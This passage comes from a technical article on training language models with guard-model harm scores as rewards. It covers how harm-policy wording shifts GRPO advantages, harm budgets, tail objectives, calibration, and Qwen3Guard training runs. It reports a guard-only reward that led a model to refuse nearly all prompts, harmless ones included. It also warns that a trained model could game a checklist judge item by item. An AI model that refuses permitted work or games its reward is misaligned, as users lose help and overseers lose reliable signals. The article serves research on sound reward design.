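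In an invented example, four refusals have unsafe probabilities of 0.010, 0.011, 0.012 and 0.013. The scores differ by at most 0.003, yet the advantages run from +1.34 for the lowest score to −1.34 for the highest. Rewording the policy in a way that reversed the order of the scores would flip the sign of all four advantages.

The effect of wording is worse than ordinary noise in one way, because the wording stays fixed throughout training. Noise raises the score of a kind of response in one group and lowers it in another, so much of it averages out over a run. But if the wording adds 0.01 to the harm score of every refusal that mentions a helpline, the optimiser gets the same push in every group that contains such a refusal, and the trained model may gradually stop mentioning helplines.

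### One group under two wordings

Here is an invented group of four responses, scored under two wordings of a harm policy. The advantages use the population standard deviation, which divides by 4 instead of 3.

| Response | p, wording A | Advantage, 1 − p | Advantage, pass/fail | p, wording B | Advantage, 1 − p | Advantage, pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | +0.73 | +0.58 | 0.15 | +0.97 | +1.00 |
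| 2 | 0.05 | +0.60 | +0.58 | 0.20 | +0.82 | +1.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.39 | +0.58 | 0.55 | −0.27 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −1.72 | −1.73 | 0.95 | −1.52 | −1.00 |

Both wordings rank the responses in the same order, so they would score equally well on a measure of ranking. But training makes response 3 more likely under wording A and less likely under wording B. With the pass/fail reward and a cut-off of 0.5, the change is larger, from +0.58 under A to −1 under B.

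With the reward 1 − p, a response has a positive advantage when its unsafe probability p is below the group's average. Under wording A, response 3 is 0.0925 below the average of 0.1925. Wording B raises p for response 3 by 0.45 and the average by 0.27. The difference of 0.18 is larger than the original margin of 0.0925, so the advantage becomes negative. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the sign, so the same test works for Dr. GRPO, which omits that step.

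A builder can run this test before training by scoring groups of sampled responses under both wordings and counting how many advantages change sign. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a related margin, which is how far a reward model's weights can move before a response's advantage changes sign.

In log-odds, wording B raises all four scores by broadly similar amounts, between 1.6 and 2.5, although it may look as if it singles out response 3. Probabilities near 0.5 are the most sensitive to such changes, so even a uniform change can reverse the sign of a response's graded advantage. The longer bank rule moved the log-odds of its one example by 2.14. Adding that amount to every log-odds value under wording A gives scores of 0.15, 0.31, 0.49 and 0.93. The graded advantage of response 3 then falls from +0.39 to −0.06. The pass/fail advantages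 stay the same because 0.49 is still below the cut-off.

A harm policy that raises the guard model's harm logit by the same amount for every response therefore changes the reward 1 − p by different amounts for different responses. If the reward were the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)), every response's reward would shift equally, and GRPO would remove the shift completely. However, that reward would give more credit for lowering p from 0.001 to 0.0001 than for lowering it from 0.50 to 0.10.

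### Adding the harm score to another reward

Most builders also reward helpfulness. If they add the two rewards before normalising, a common shift in the harm score still cancels, but a change in its spread doesn't. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that the reward with the larger variance dominates the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

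σ_i / σ

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is that of the sum.

As an invented example, suppose the safety and helpfulness rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.25 within a group. Their sum has a standard deviation of √(0.06² + 0.25²), or 0.257, so the safety reward has a correlation of 0.23 with the advantage. If a rewording doubles the safety spread to 0.12 and keeps the ranking, the correlation rises to 0.43. By editing the policy text, the builder has nearly doubled the influence of safety without changing the weights in the reward formula.

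Ichihara and colleagues found that such an imbalance can have severe effects in English-to-Japanese translation. They trained models on the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, and the readability score varied more. GRPO training raised the Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English.

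Their alternative, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so rescaling the harm score no longer changes its influence. With this method, the same Llama model reached 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. A drawback for harm scores is that groups of nearly identical refusals also get a full-sized safety signal, so tiny differences between them would count as much as real differences in helpfulness.

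When the harm penalty is clipped, a rewording that raises every score by the same amount can still change the difference between two responses' rewards. Suppose the penalty is zero up to an unsafe probability of 0.2 and grows above it. Responses at 0.05 and 0.15 get no penalty. If a rewording adds 0.1 to both, the second moves to 0.25 and gets a penalty, while the first still gets none. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 can have the same effect. Responses at 0.30 and 0.45 both pass, but after a shift of 0.1 only the first does.

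A gate, which replaces the helpfulness score when a response is unsafe, produces the largest jumps in reward. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes such a reward, which uses the guard model Qwen3Guard. Normally, the reward is a score from a separate helpfulness model. If Qwen3Guard labels the response unsafe, the reward is the smaller of −10 and the helpfulness score. If it labels the response a refusal, the reward is the smaller of −5 and the helpfulness score.

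In an invented example, four responses have helpfulness scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If all are safe and none is a refusal, normalisation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If a rewording flips only the most helpful response to "unsafe", its reward drops to −10 and the advantages become −1.71, +0.78, +0.57 and +0.36. The least helpful response now has a positive advantage, and the differences among the three responses still judged safe have shrunk, so the flip also changes how the model learns from responses whose verdicts stayed the same.

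### Harm budgets

Some builders set a limit on harm instead of choosing a weight for it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. The goal was for every response to have a cost of zero or less, but this could not be enforced for every possible response, so the paper limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable constant to make the limit stricter or looser. Annotators called a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories. Because these annotations define harm, changing the definition would take new labels and a new cost model, whereas with a guard model it takes only an edit to the harm policy.

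If the unsafe probability serves as the cost, the limit is that its average must not exceed a budget ε. Training then maximises

r − λ × (p − ε)

where r is the helpfulness reward and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that adjusts itself. It rises while the average unsafe probability exceeds the budget and falls when the average is below it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the same formula for a general cost. With a KL penalty and a fixed λ, raising the scores of some responses by δ multiplies their odds against the others by exp(−λδ / β). At β = 0.1 and λ = 2, the bank rule's shift of 0.128 cuts the odds to 0.08 instead of 0.28.

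The multiplier depends on the level of the scores as well as on their differences, so a common shift no longer cancels. If the scores are too high by b on average, a budget of ε on the scores is a budget of ε − b on actual harm. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, derives three possible outcomes from this. Here they are for a budget of 10%, with invented biases:

| Average bias b of the wording | Limit on actual harm, ε − b | Outcome |
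|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | 5% | If the model can meet this limit, λ settles and holds harm at 5% |
| +0.12 | −2% | No model can meet this limit, so λ rises to its maximum |
| −0.05 | 15% | If the model already causes less harm than this, λ stays at zero |

Wording alone could decide whether a model meets a harm budget. In Zhang's test of judge prompts, DeepSeek V3 would have met a 20% budget under the most lenient prompt (13.3% judged harmful) but far exceeded it under the harshest (37.5%).

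Han tested the theory by training a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with budgets of 10% for harmful help and 10% for refusing harmless requests. The scores came from a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters, not from a guard model. On harmless prompts, the scoring model gave an average refusal probability of 18%, but the labelled refusal rate was 2%. This 16-point overestimate lowered the limit on actual refusals from 10% to −6%, which no model can meet.

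The refusal multiplier rose to 2.8 in one run of 80 steps, although a separate judge found refusals in only 2% of answers to harmless requests. Each step changes the multiplier by 0.5 times the excess over the budget, so an excess of 0.08 (0.18 − 0.10) would add 3.2 over 80 steps, close to the observed 2.8.

This spurious pressure against refusing also weakened the harm budget. On average over three runs, 8.9% of answers to adversarial prompts were harmful without a budget and 7.6% with the uncorrected budget. The share fell to 4.8% after Han used labelled responses to fit a correction and applied it to both the penalty and the budget.

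The bias in this experiment came from the scoring model and method, not from a rewording. But Han also distorted the scores without changing their order, for instance by raising each probability to a power. A power of one half would turn 0.04 into 0.20 and 0.25 into 0.50. These distortions produced all three predicted outcomes in every run. A rewording that shifts scores without changing their order should do the same, though nobody seems to have tried this with a guard model.

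GRPO's normalisation can hide the problem by stopping the budget from affecting training. On harmful prompts, Han's reward was 1 − p minus a penalty of λp, where λ is the budget's multiplier, for a total of 1 − (1 + λ)p. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor 1 + λ, so the multiplier does not affect the advantages. In Han's runs with this form, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 and harm did not fall. Han restored the multiplier's effect in some runs by leaving out the division and in others by normalising each objective before weighting it. A builder who makes either change should first check the average score under the chosen wording, because the multiplier will then act on any bias in that score.

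A statistical guarantee doesn't remove this bias. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a successor to Safe RLHF that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee. Such a guarantee accounts for the limited number of sampled responses. But if the harm policy makes every score 0.05 too low, the guarantee still applies to those scores, and actual harm can exceed the limit by 0.05.

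### Objectives that focus on the worst responses

An average can hide rare but serious harm. A budget of 10% is met if every response has an unsafe probability of 0.1, or if one in ten has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0. A builder who cares about the second case can use a tail objective, commonly conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average unsafe probability of the worst α share of responses. With α = 3% and 100 responses, CVaR is the average over the three responses with the highest unsafe probabilities.

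If a rewording raises every score by 0.05, CVaR also rises by 0.05 and the same responses stay in the tail. This does not affect training if the builder minimises CVaR, but a fixed limit on CVaR has the same problem as a limit on the average. If a rewording changes the order of the responses near the top, different responses enter the tail.

Here are invented scores for the five highest-scoring of 100 responses. The other 95 have lower scores that stay the same.

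| Response | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Script for a phone scam | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Threatening letter | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Guide to breaking into a car | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Advice on drug doses | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Advice on hiding income from tax | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Average of the worst three | 0.930 | 0.933 |

CVaR barely changes, and the average over all 100 responses rises by 0.001, but wording B replaces two of the three responses in the tail. Under wording A, training discourages the scam script, the threat and the break-in guide. Under wording B, it discourages the scam script and the two pieces of advice. The threat and the break-in guide no longer count toward the objective, even though they still score above 0.8.

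The reason lies in the gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights. If t is the score at the edge of the tail, minimising CVaR gives each response a weight of

max(0, p − t) / α

CVaR gives zero weight to responses that score below t. A response whose score falls from 0.93 to 0.86 can therefore lose its entire penalty, whereas with an ordinary average it would lose only a little.

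Guard models may be especially prone to such reordering because they tend to give extreme scores. If twenty responses have unsafe probabilities between 0.995 and 0.999, differences in the third decimal place determine which of them form the tail. A builder should therefore compare both the tail's average score and which responses are in it under several wordings. In the example, one of the three responses stays in the tail, an overlap of 33%. If the two wordings ranked responses independently, the expected overlap would equal α, or 3%.

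Comparing the trained model with a reference model under the same wording avoids some of these problems. RAD, another successor to Safe RLHF described in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, imposes a condition called dominance on the whole distribution of costs. In its simplest form, this means that at every possible threshold, the trained model's share of responses above it is no larger than the reference model's. A rewording can change whether this condition holds only if it changes the order of some responses, because a rewording that keeps the order moves both models' scores in the same way.

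### What happens when a category is missing

If the harm policy leaves out a category and the guard model follows the text exactly, responses that violate only that category score as low as harmless ones. At the KL optimum, the trained model can produce these responses more often than it did before training, because probability taken away from penalised responses moves to other responses.

Suppose half of a reference model's answers to a certain prompt help with a crime, 30% give dangerous medical advice, and 20% are refusals. The table shows the optimum for the reward 1 − p at β = 0.1, with and without a category for medical advice in the harm policy. All the numbers are invented.

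| Answer | Reference share | p, category included | Share at optimum | p, category missing | Share at optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with a crime | 50% | 0.90 | 0.04% | 0.90 | 0.02% |
| Dangerous medical advice | 30% | 0.90 | 0.02% | 0.05 | 53% |
| Refusal | 20% | 0.02 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 47% |

With the category missing, the share of dangerous medical advice rises from 30% to 53%, even though this advice gets slightly less reward than a refusal. The share lost by the criminal help goes to both the medical advice and the refusals, roughly in proportion to how common each was in the reference model.

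A helpfulness reward makes this worse. Suppose the medical advice scores 0.3 higher than a refusal on helpfulness, and the builder adds the helpfulness score to 1 − p. At β = 0.1, the extra reward multiplies the odds of advice against refusal by exp(3), or about 20. Advice would then make up about 96% of the answers at the optimum. If the policy includes the category, the harm penalty of 0.88 outweighs the gain of 0.3, and refusals still make up more than 99% of the answers.

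When every response to a prompt is either harmless or violates only the missing category, a pass/fail reward gives them all the same value and GRPO gets no signal. Some developers remove such prompts before training. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* sampled eight responses to each prompt and dropped the prompt if all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe. Han similarly kept only the 130 of 598 candidate prompts whose four responses received mixed verdicts. This filtering saves compute, but if the judge's harm policy lacks a category, it will tend to remove the prompts that would have revealed the gap.

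Published policies differ in their categories. Qwen3Guard's list includes violence, copyright and politically sensitive falsehoods, but not specialised advice, which is a category in Meta's list for Llama Guard. The broad harm question that Lee and colleagues used gives "violence, weapons, crime, self-harm, abuse, or hateful/harassing content" as examples, so the judge has to decide whether bad medical advice also counts as harm.

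The result is different for guard models like DynaGuard-8B, which often keep flagging texts after the rule against them is gone. Deleting a category leaves a partial penalty on what the guard model still recognises from its training. Suppose blunt medical advice still scores 0.60 after the deletion, while the same advice with a disclaimer scores 0.05. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies the odds of the disclaimer version relative to the blunt one by exp(5.5), or about 245. A builder who deleted the category to permit such advice would get a model that adds disclaimers. If the builder omitted the category by mistake, the model would give dangerous advice in a form that the guard model rarely flags.

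## Making the score depend less on one wording

A builder whose scores move too much with the wording can act before training starts. The options differ in how many labelled texts they need and in what each score costs:

| Option | Labelled texts | Cost per scored response | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over K wordings | None | K calls | General-purpose image-and-text models |
| Select and calibrate one wording | About 8,100 in the main test | 1 call | The same models; calibration alone also on guard models |
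| Lock the rubric into a checklist | 200 | 1 call with 2.2 to 3.8 times the tokens | General-purpose models grading essays and other texts |
| Fine-tune the judge for consistency | None, but a training run | 1 call | Guard models, with reworded responses |

A run like those of Lee and colleagues needs about 30,700 harm scores. Averaging each score over three wordings would take about 92,000 guard-model calls, and averaging over 15 would take about 461,000.

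### Averaging over several wordings

One method is to average the guard model's unsafe probability over K equivalent wordings of the policy. If the wordings act like independent draws from a larger set, the standard deviation due to wording falls from σ to σ/√K. In the 15-prompt test by Weng and colleagues, σ averaged 0.16 to 0.30, so averaging would reduce it to 0.07–0.13 with five wordings and 0.04–0.08 with 15. Even with 15, it would be about as large as the spread of 0.06 within groups early in Lee and colleagues' Llama runs, although GRPO cancels any part of the shift that is the same for all responses to a prompt.

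In the previous section's invented group of four responses, response 3 had an advantage of +0.39 under wording A and −0.27 under wording B. Averaging the two wordings gives scores of 0.085, 0.125, 0.325 and 0.775. The advantage of response 3 becomes −0.01, so training on it barely changes its probability.

Weng and colleagues measured the benefit by negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that a score gives to the correct label. NLL penalizes confident errors heavily: −ln(q) is 0.11 when q is 0.9 and 2.30 when q is 0.1. If two wordings give an unsafe text scores of 0.9 and 0.1, their average NLL is 1.20, but the NLL of their mean score, 0.5, is only 0.69. In general, the NLL of a mean score is never higher than the average NLL of the individual wordings.

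The 15-prompt mean did better than this guarantee. It had a lower NLL than the best single prompt on 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, even though the researchers used the test labels to find that prompt. A typical set of three prompts gave 60% of the full mean's improvement over a typical single prompt, a set of five gave 76%, and a set of seven gave 83%. But sets of the same size varied a lot. The NLL of three-prompt sets ranged from 0.66 at the 10th percentile to 1.28 at the 90th.

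These percentages probably overstate the benefit for a reward. A typical single prompt had an NLL of 1.54, more than twice the 0.693 from always answering 0.5, and the full mean reached only 0.684. Much of the gain therefore came from making scores less extreme. GRPO depends more on how responses rank against each other, and ranking improved only slightly. The mean scored an unsafe input above a safe one 73.1% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the median prompt.

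The stronger argument for averaging is that it protects against an unlucky choice of prompt. On 11 of the 14 combinations, at least one of the 15 prompts ranked inputs worse than chance, while the mean never fell below 60%.

The result also depends on whether the builder averages probabilities or log-odds. Weng and colleagues compared 13 rules for aggregating scores without labels, and the plain mean of the probabilities had the lowest NLL on 12 of the 14 combinations. Averaging log-odds did much worse because one overconfident score can dominate the average. For scores of 0.999, 0.5 and 0.5, the mean probability is 0.67, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.91.

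Averaging cannot remove an error that all the wordings share. If the guard model scores medical disclaimers 0.2 too low under every wording, the mean is also 0.2 too low. On the second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, the mean had a higher NLL than a constant score of 0.403 for five of the seven models. That constant is the share of unsafe images in the first benchmark's training data.

A variant that needs no extra guard-model calls would draw one wording at random for each group of responses. The effects of individual wordings would partly average out over the run. All responses in a group would have to share the wording, because otherwise the differences between wordings would add noise to the advantages. This variant seems untested.

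### Choosing and calibrating one wording

A builder who has labelled texts can look for one good wording and correct its probabilities. Weng and colleagues combined their 15 prompts with four treatments, which gave 60 candidates per model. The first leaves the score unchanged. Temperature scaling divides the score's log-odds by a fitted constant, Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted constant and adds another, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. They chose the candidate with the lowest cross-validated NLL on 8,109 labelled images from UnsafeBench, and fitted the same treatments to the 15-prompt mean for comparison.

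| Score | Calls | NLL on UnsafeBench test images | NLL on HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, not calibrated | 15 | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| Best calibrated single prompt | 1 | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Calibrated mean | 15 | 0.566 | 0.651 |
| Constant score of 0.403 | 0 | 0.666 | 0.685 |

The calibrated single prompt beat the calibrated mean for all seven models on new images from UnsafeBench, but did worse than the mean for six of the seven on HoliSafe-Bench, where nothing was refitted. Gemma-3-12B accounted for about half of the average deficit on HoliSafe-Bench, so the typical difference is smaller than the average in the table. The single prompt was also barely better than the constant on HoliSafe-Bench, so most of the benefit of the labels was lost.

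Choosing a reward prompt by its uncalibrated NLL is dangerous. For Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, this method picked the "Binary safety decision required" prompt, which ranked images worse than guessing. With Qwen, that prompt misclassified 59% of the training images, compared with 31% for the median prompt. But it had the lowest NLL because only 29% of its errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 71% for the median prompt. Selecting the prompt and its calibration together avoided picking it, since calibration can correct the overconfidence of better prompts. A builder should still check the ranking on labelled responses to the same prompt, because those are the comparisons GRPO makes.

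Calibration can leave a model's wrong verdicts in place. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of a pool of labelled texts and tested it on the other half. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but no verdict changed. Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of harmless texts, and OLMo-2-7B still missed 54% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B also had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models before any correction, so a low calibration error does not mean that a model classifies texts well.

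Calibration changes a graded reward because it changes the distances between scores. In the same invented group under wording A, the scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, and a temperature of 2 turns them into 0.125, 0.187, 0.250 and 0.551. The order and the verdicts stay the same, but the advantage of response 3 falls from +0.39 to +0.17. Isotonic regression can remove the safety signal, because a group whose responses all land on one step gets identical scores. The search chose isotonic regression for two of the seven models, but this method suits a filter better than a reward.

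### Why a fit may fail during training

A pass/fail reward needs a cut-off, and cut-offs transferred badly too. Weng and colleagues set each one so that at most 5% of the safe UnsafeBench training images would count as unsafe:

| Score | False alarms on UnsafeBench test images | False alarms on HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best calibrated single prompt | 5.1% | 19.5% |
| Calibrated mean | 6.0% | 17.4% |

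The mean had the same false-alarm rates without calibration, as expected, because Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores and the fitted cut-off moves with them. For individual models, the uncalibrated mean's false-alarm rate on HoliSafe-Bench ranged from 2.6% to 27.0%. A builder who used such a cut-off in a pass/fail reward and planned to penalise one harmless response in twenty might penalise one in six.

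The data a filter scores changes when its users change, but the data a reward scores changes because training itself shifts the responses towards whatever the guard model scores as safe. Suppose that at the start of training, 100 responses score about 0.10 and 10 of them are harmful answers with a disclaimer, so the score is well calibrated there. If the harmful answers also get higher helpfulness scores, training may triple their number. Then 30 of 120 responses with that score are harmful, or 25%, but the calibration fitted at the start still gives 10%.

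Results for guard models also suggest that a temperature fitted on one set of texts works less well on others. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of their nine guard models on the user prompts in XSTest and applied it to chatbot responses from four other datasets. The average calibration error fell for eight of the models, but by less than a fifth. Llama Guard 3's error fell from 24.0% to 22.0%, while MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu found much larger improvements when testing on the same pool of texts used for fitting, though mostly with different models.

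Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It measures the guard model's bias on a blank text and corrects other scores for it. This helped most guard models on user prompts but raised Llama Guard 3's error on responses to 30.6%. Anyone calibrating a reward should therefore label responses from the model being trained, and label a fresh sample from later checkpoints to check whether the calibration still holds.

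### Locking the rubric into a checklist

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a system meant to keep a judge from interpreting the same written criteria differently from one prompt to the next. A language model converts the rubric once into a fixed specification with 20 checklist items, score boundaries and rules of evidence. RULERS stores the specification with a hash, a short code that changes if any character changes, and reuses it for every text.

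The judge then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present. It must support its marks with quotations, which a program checks against the text. Finally, a regression fitted on 200 human-scored examples turns the marks into a score on the human scale.

The researchers tested RULERS with four general-purpose models on two sets of student essays, a set of summaries and a set of short texts generated from data. They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. RULERS was the best of five methods in 14 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini on one essay set, it reached 0.71, compared with 0.46 for asking the model directly for a score. Applying the same calibration to the direct scores raised their agreement only to 0.54, so the checklist and quotations also contributed.

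The evidence for the locking step itself is weaker. When the judge had to interpret the raw rubric each time, agreement with humans fell by 0.02 to 0.07 on all four datasets, but none of these drops is large compared with its standard error. RULERS kept roughly the same agreement when the researchers paraphrased the rubric or reversed its order. But agreement is an average over many texts, so it can stay the same while individual scores change, and a reward depends on the individual scores.

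Locking also moves the choice of wording earlier. When Hong and colleagues converted the same rubric three times, the checklists always had 20 items but differed in the kinds of evidence they required. The builder therefore fixes one of several possible interpretations, and any gap in the original rubric stays in the checklist.

A harm policy in a guard model's prompt is already the same text on every call, so RULERS would add only the checklist. Most guard models return only a verdict and perhaps a category, so a builder would need a general-purpose judge or a separate call per item to score the checklist. Hong and colleagues also warn that a transparent, standardised evaluator may be easier to game. Reinforcement learning would increase that risk, because the trained model could learn to satisfy the items one by one.

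### Fine-tuning the guard model for consistency

*Guarding the Meaning* tested a training method on six guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. The method generates paraphrases of chatbot responses, computes one target score for each set, and trains the guard model to give every paraphrase in the set that score. The average flip rate across three score ranges fell from 45% to 25% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and from 35% to 7% for the smaller ShieldGemma.

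Training the guard models towards the mean or median of the paraphrases' scores made them consistent partly by pushing all scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a labelled test fell by 0.6 to 1.5%. Training on an average can thus strengthen an existing lean. A target that leaned away from unusually safe outliers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 2.8% on average.

The same method could use paraphrases of the harm policy instead of paraphrases of the responses, but the paper didn't try this. A guard model that learns to ignore differences in policy wording may also ignore real changes in the policy's threshold, so the training data should include policies that reverse the correct verdict.

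### Recording the reward

Whichever option the builder chooses, small details still affect the score, so a record should make it possible to compute the same reward again:

| Part of the reward | What to store |
|---|---|
| Harm policy | The exact text of every wording, with line breaks, and its hash |
| Template | All other text in the prompt, the order of its parts and the separators |
| Guard model | The exact version of the weights and tokenizer, and the numerical precision |
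| Verdict | The two verdict tokens, the position where the program reads them, and the softmax used |
| Aggregation | How the program combines wordings and rules, such as a mean or a maximum |
| Calibration | The type of mapping, its fitted constants and the data behind them |
| Reward | The formula or cut-off, and the weight relative to other rewards |

Zhang recommends publishing the judge model and the exact prompt, and suggests reporting the range of results across several wordings. The Judge Card from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* covers much of the same information, including the output format and parsing rule.

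The builder should also store a fixed set of responses and rescore it after every edit to the policy. For example, 200 prompts with eight responses each would require 1,600 harm scores, about 5% of the number in one of Lee and colleagues' runs. Keeping the responses grouped by prompt lets the builder count how many advantages change sign. The builder should first rescore the set under the old policy. If those scores differ from the stored ones, something other than the policy has changed, such as the software.

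Anyone who edits the policy should record, before seeing the new scores, whether the edit is a rewording or a threshold change and which responses they expect it to affect. Otherwise it is too easy to explain any result afterwards.

### An example of an edit log

Suppose version 1.0 of a harm policy contains the rule "The assistant must not give doses for prescription drugs." Of the stored responses, 100 quote a dose from a drug's official leaflet and 300 give other doses. In earlier tests, switching between equivalent wordings moved the median log-odds of such responses by at most 0.3. All the numbers are invented.

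| Version | Edit | Logged as | Median shift, leaflet doses | Median shift, other doses | Verdict flips | Advantages that change sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | "must not give" becomes "is prohibited from giving" | Rewording | +0.1 | +0.1 | 4 | 1% |
| 1.2 | "is prohibited from giving" becomes "should avoid giving" | Rewording | −0.7 | −0.6 | 41 | 6% |
| 2.0 | Version 1.1 plus "Doses printed on the official leaflet are allowed." | Threshold change | −2.1 | −0.2 | 78 | 9% |

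The builder accepts version 1.1 because both shifts lie within the range for equivalent wordings. Version 1.2 fails as a rewording because its softer verb lowered the scores of all dose answers, which made the rule more lenient in general. If the builder wants that leniency, they should log it as a threshold change and note which answers the policy should newly allow. Here the builder withdraws version 1.2 and returns to 1.1.

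Version 2.0 flips the most verdicts but is still acceptable. Scores for leaflet doses fell by far more than rewording alone usually causes, while scores for other doses changed by no more than the usual amount. If scores for leaflet doses had fallen by only 0.2, the builder would have had to reject the edit, because so small a change would mean the guard model was not applying the new exception.

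When the reward averages over several wordings, a threshold change has to be made in all of them. If only one of five includes the leaflet exception, and it lowers a score from 0.80 to 0.30, the average falls only to 0.70 and the response still counts as unsafe. A calibrated reward also needs new labels, since the old ones still mark leaflet doses as violations.

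## What published training runs on guard scores show

No published study appears to have trained the same model twice with the same guard model, prompts and reward formula, changing only the wording of the harm policy. That would be the cleanest test of the wording's effect. Existing training runs do show what models learn from guard scores, and some varied something close to the wording, such as the line between safe and unsafe or the principles that a general-purpose judge applied.

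### Qwen3Guard and the line between safe and unsafe

Alibaba's guard model Qwen3Guard has three labels instead of two. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines "Unsafe" as content that is harmful in most situations, "Safe" as content that is acceptable in most situations, and "Controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose standards apply.

The developers identified controversial texts by disagreement between classifiers, not by a written definition. They split the training data into two halves and trained two classifiers on each half, varying the ratio of safe to unsafe examples so that one leaned towards "unsafe" and the other towards "safe". Each pair then labelled the other half of the data, and texts on which the two classifiers disagreed became Controversial. A builder can count these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode) without changing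 the harm policy in the prompt.

The choice of mode matters a great deal on some test sets. These are the F1 scores of the 4-billion-parameter version:

| Test set | Texts | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | User prompts | 69.5 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | User prompts | 90.8 | 76.3 |
| SafeRLHF | Chatbot responses | 69.8 | 64.5 |

Counting the Controversial texts as safe instead of unsafe gains 13 points on ToxicChat and loses more than 14 on Aegis. Neither mode is more accurate in general, because ToxicChat's labellers used a more permissive standard than Aegis's.

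The gap is smaller for responses, which are what a reward scores. SafeRLHF had the largest gap of the seven response sets, at about 5 points. The developers suspect that labels differ more between datasets for prompts because some datasets label a risky question as unsafe, while others base the label on whether the answer is harmful. The boundary could still matter more in training than these figures suggest, because borderline answers may make up more of what the reward scores as a model stops giving plainly unsafe ones.

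The developers used Qwen3Guard-4B to train Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model that can answer directly (non-thinking mode) or reason first (thinking mode). The first reward, called guard-only, was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer "Safe", and 0 otherwise, so "Controversial" responses scored 0. The training algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, compares responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does.

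The second reward, called hybrid, is the gated one described earlier: a helpfulness score that drops sharply for unsafe responses and refusals. To avoid grading the trained models with the guard model that had rewarded them, the developers used two other judges, Qwen3-235B and WildGuard:

| Mode | Reward | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
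| Non-thinking | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Non-thinking | Hybrid | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| Thinking | Before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

With the guard-only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything. The reward favored this because every training prompt was harmful and a refusal always counted as safe. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the non-thinking model's 96.6% refusal rate covers all of them, it must have refused at least 64% of the harmless prompts, because the harmful ones make up only 90.5% of the set.

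The hybrid reward nearly eliminated refusals and kept most of the safety gain, though how much it kept depends on the judge. In non-thinking mode, Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% of the answers as unsafe and WildGuard classified 1.9% as unsafe, so the two judges evidently differ in what they count as unsafe.

The treatment of Controversial responses may have contributed to the difference between the two runs, but the report is ambiguous about how the hybrid reward scored them. The reward's formula penalises "unsafe" responses. Read literally, this means a Controversial response is not penalised and keeps its helpfulness score. But the explanation under the formula refers to the test for "safe", which Controversial responses fail, and so would be penalised. If the literal reading is right, some of the answers that Qwen3-235B classified as unsafe may be Controversial ones that the reward did not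 penalise.

The comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the boundary, because the hybrid reward also added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing. Either addition alone could explain the drop in refusals. A third run that used the guard-only reward and counted Controversial as safe would have isolated that effect. It would still have tested a change in threshold rather than wording, since the text in Qwen3Guard's prompt would have stayed the same.

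Later work has kept Qwen3Guard's instructions fixed too. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, loads the same judge prompts for every response to a harmful request. For harmless requests it switches to instructions about helpfulness, so that a refusal counts against the model. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, compares a reward based on detailed rubrics with a baseline that gives 1 or −1 according to Qwen3Guard's verdict. The two rewards differ in their judge, criteria and scale, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of wording.

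### The harm question in the Jev runs

Lee and colleagues changed one part of the reward at a time, which makes their study the most informative one about guard scores as rewards. They did not vary the harm question, which they chose on development data and froze before training.

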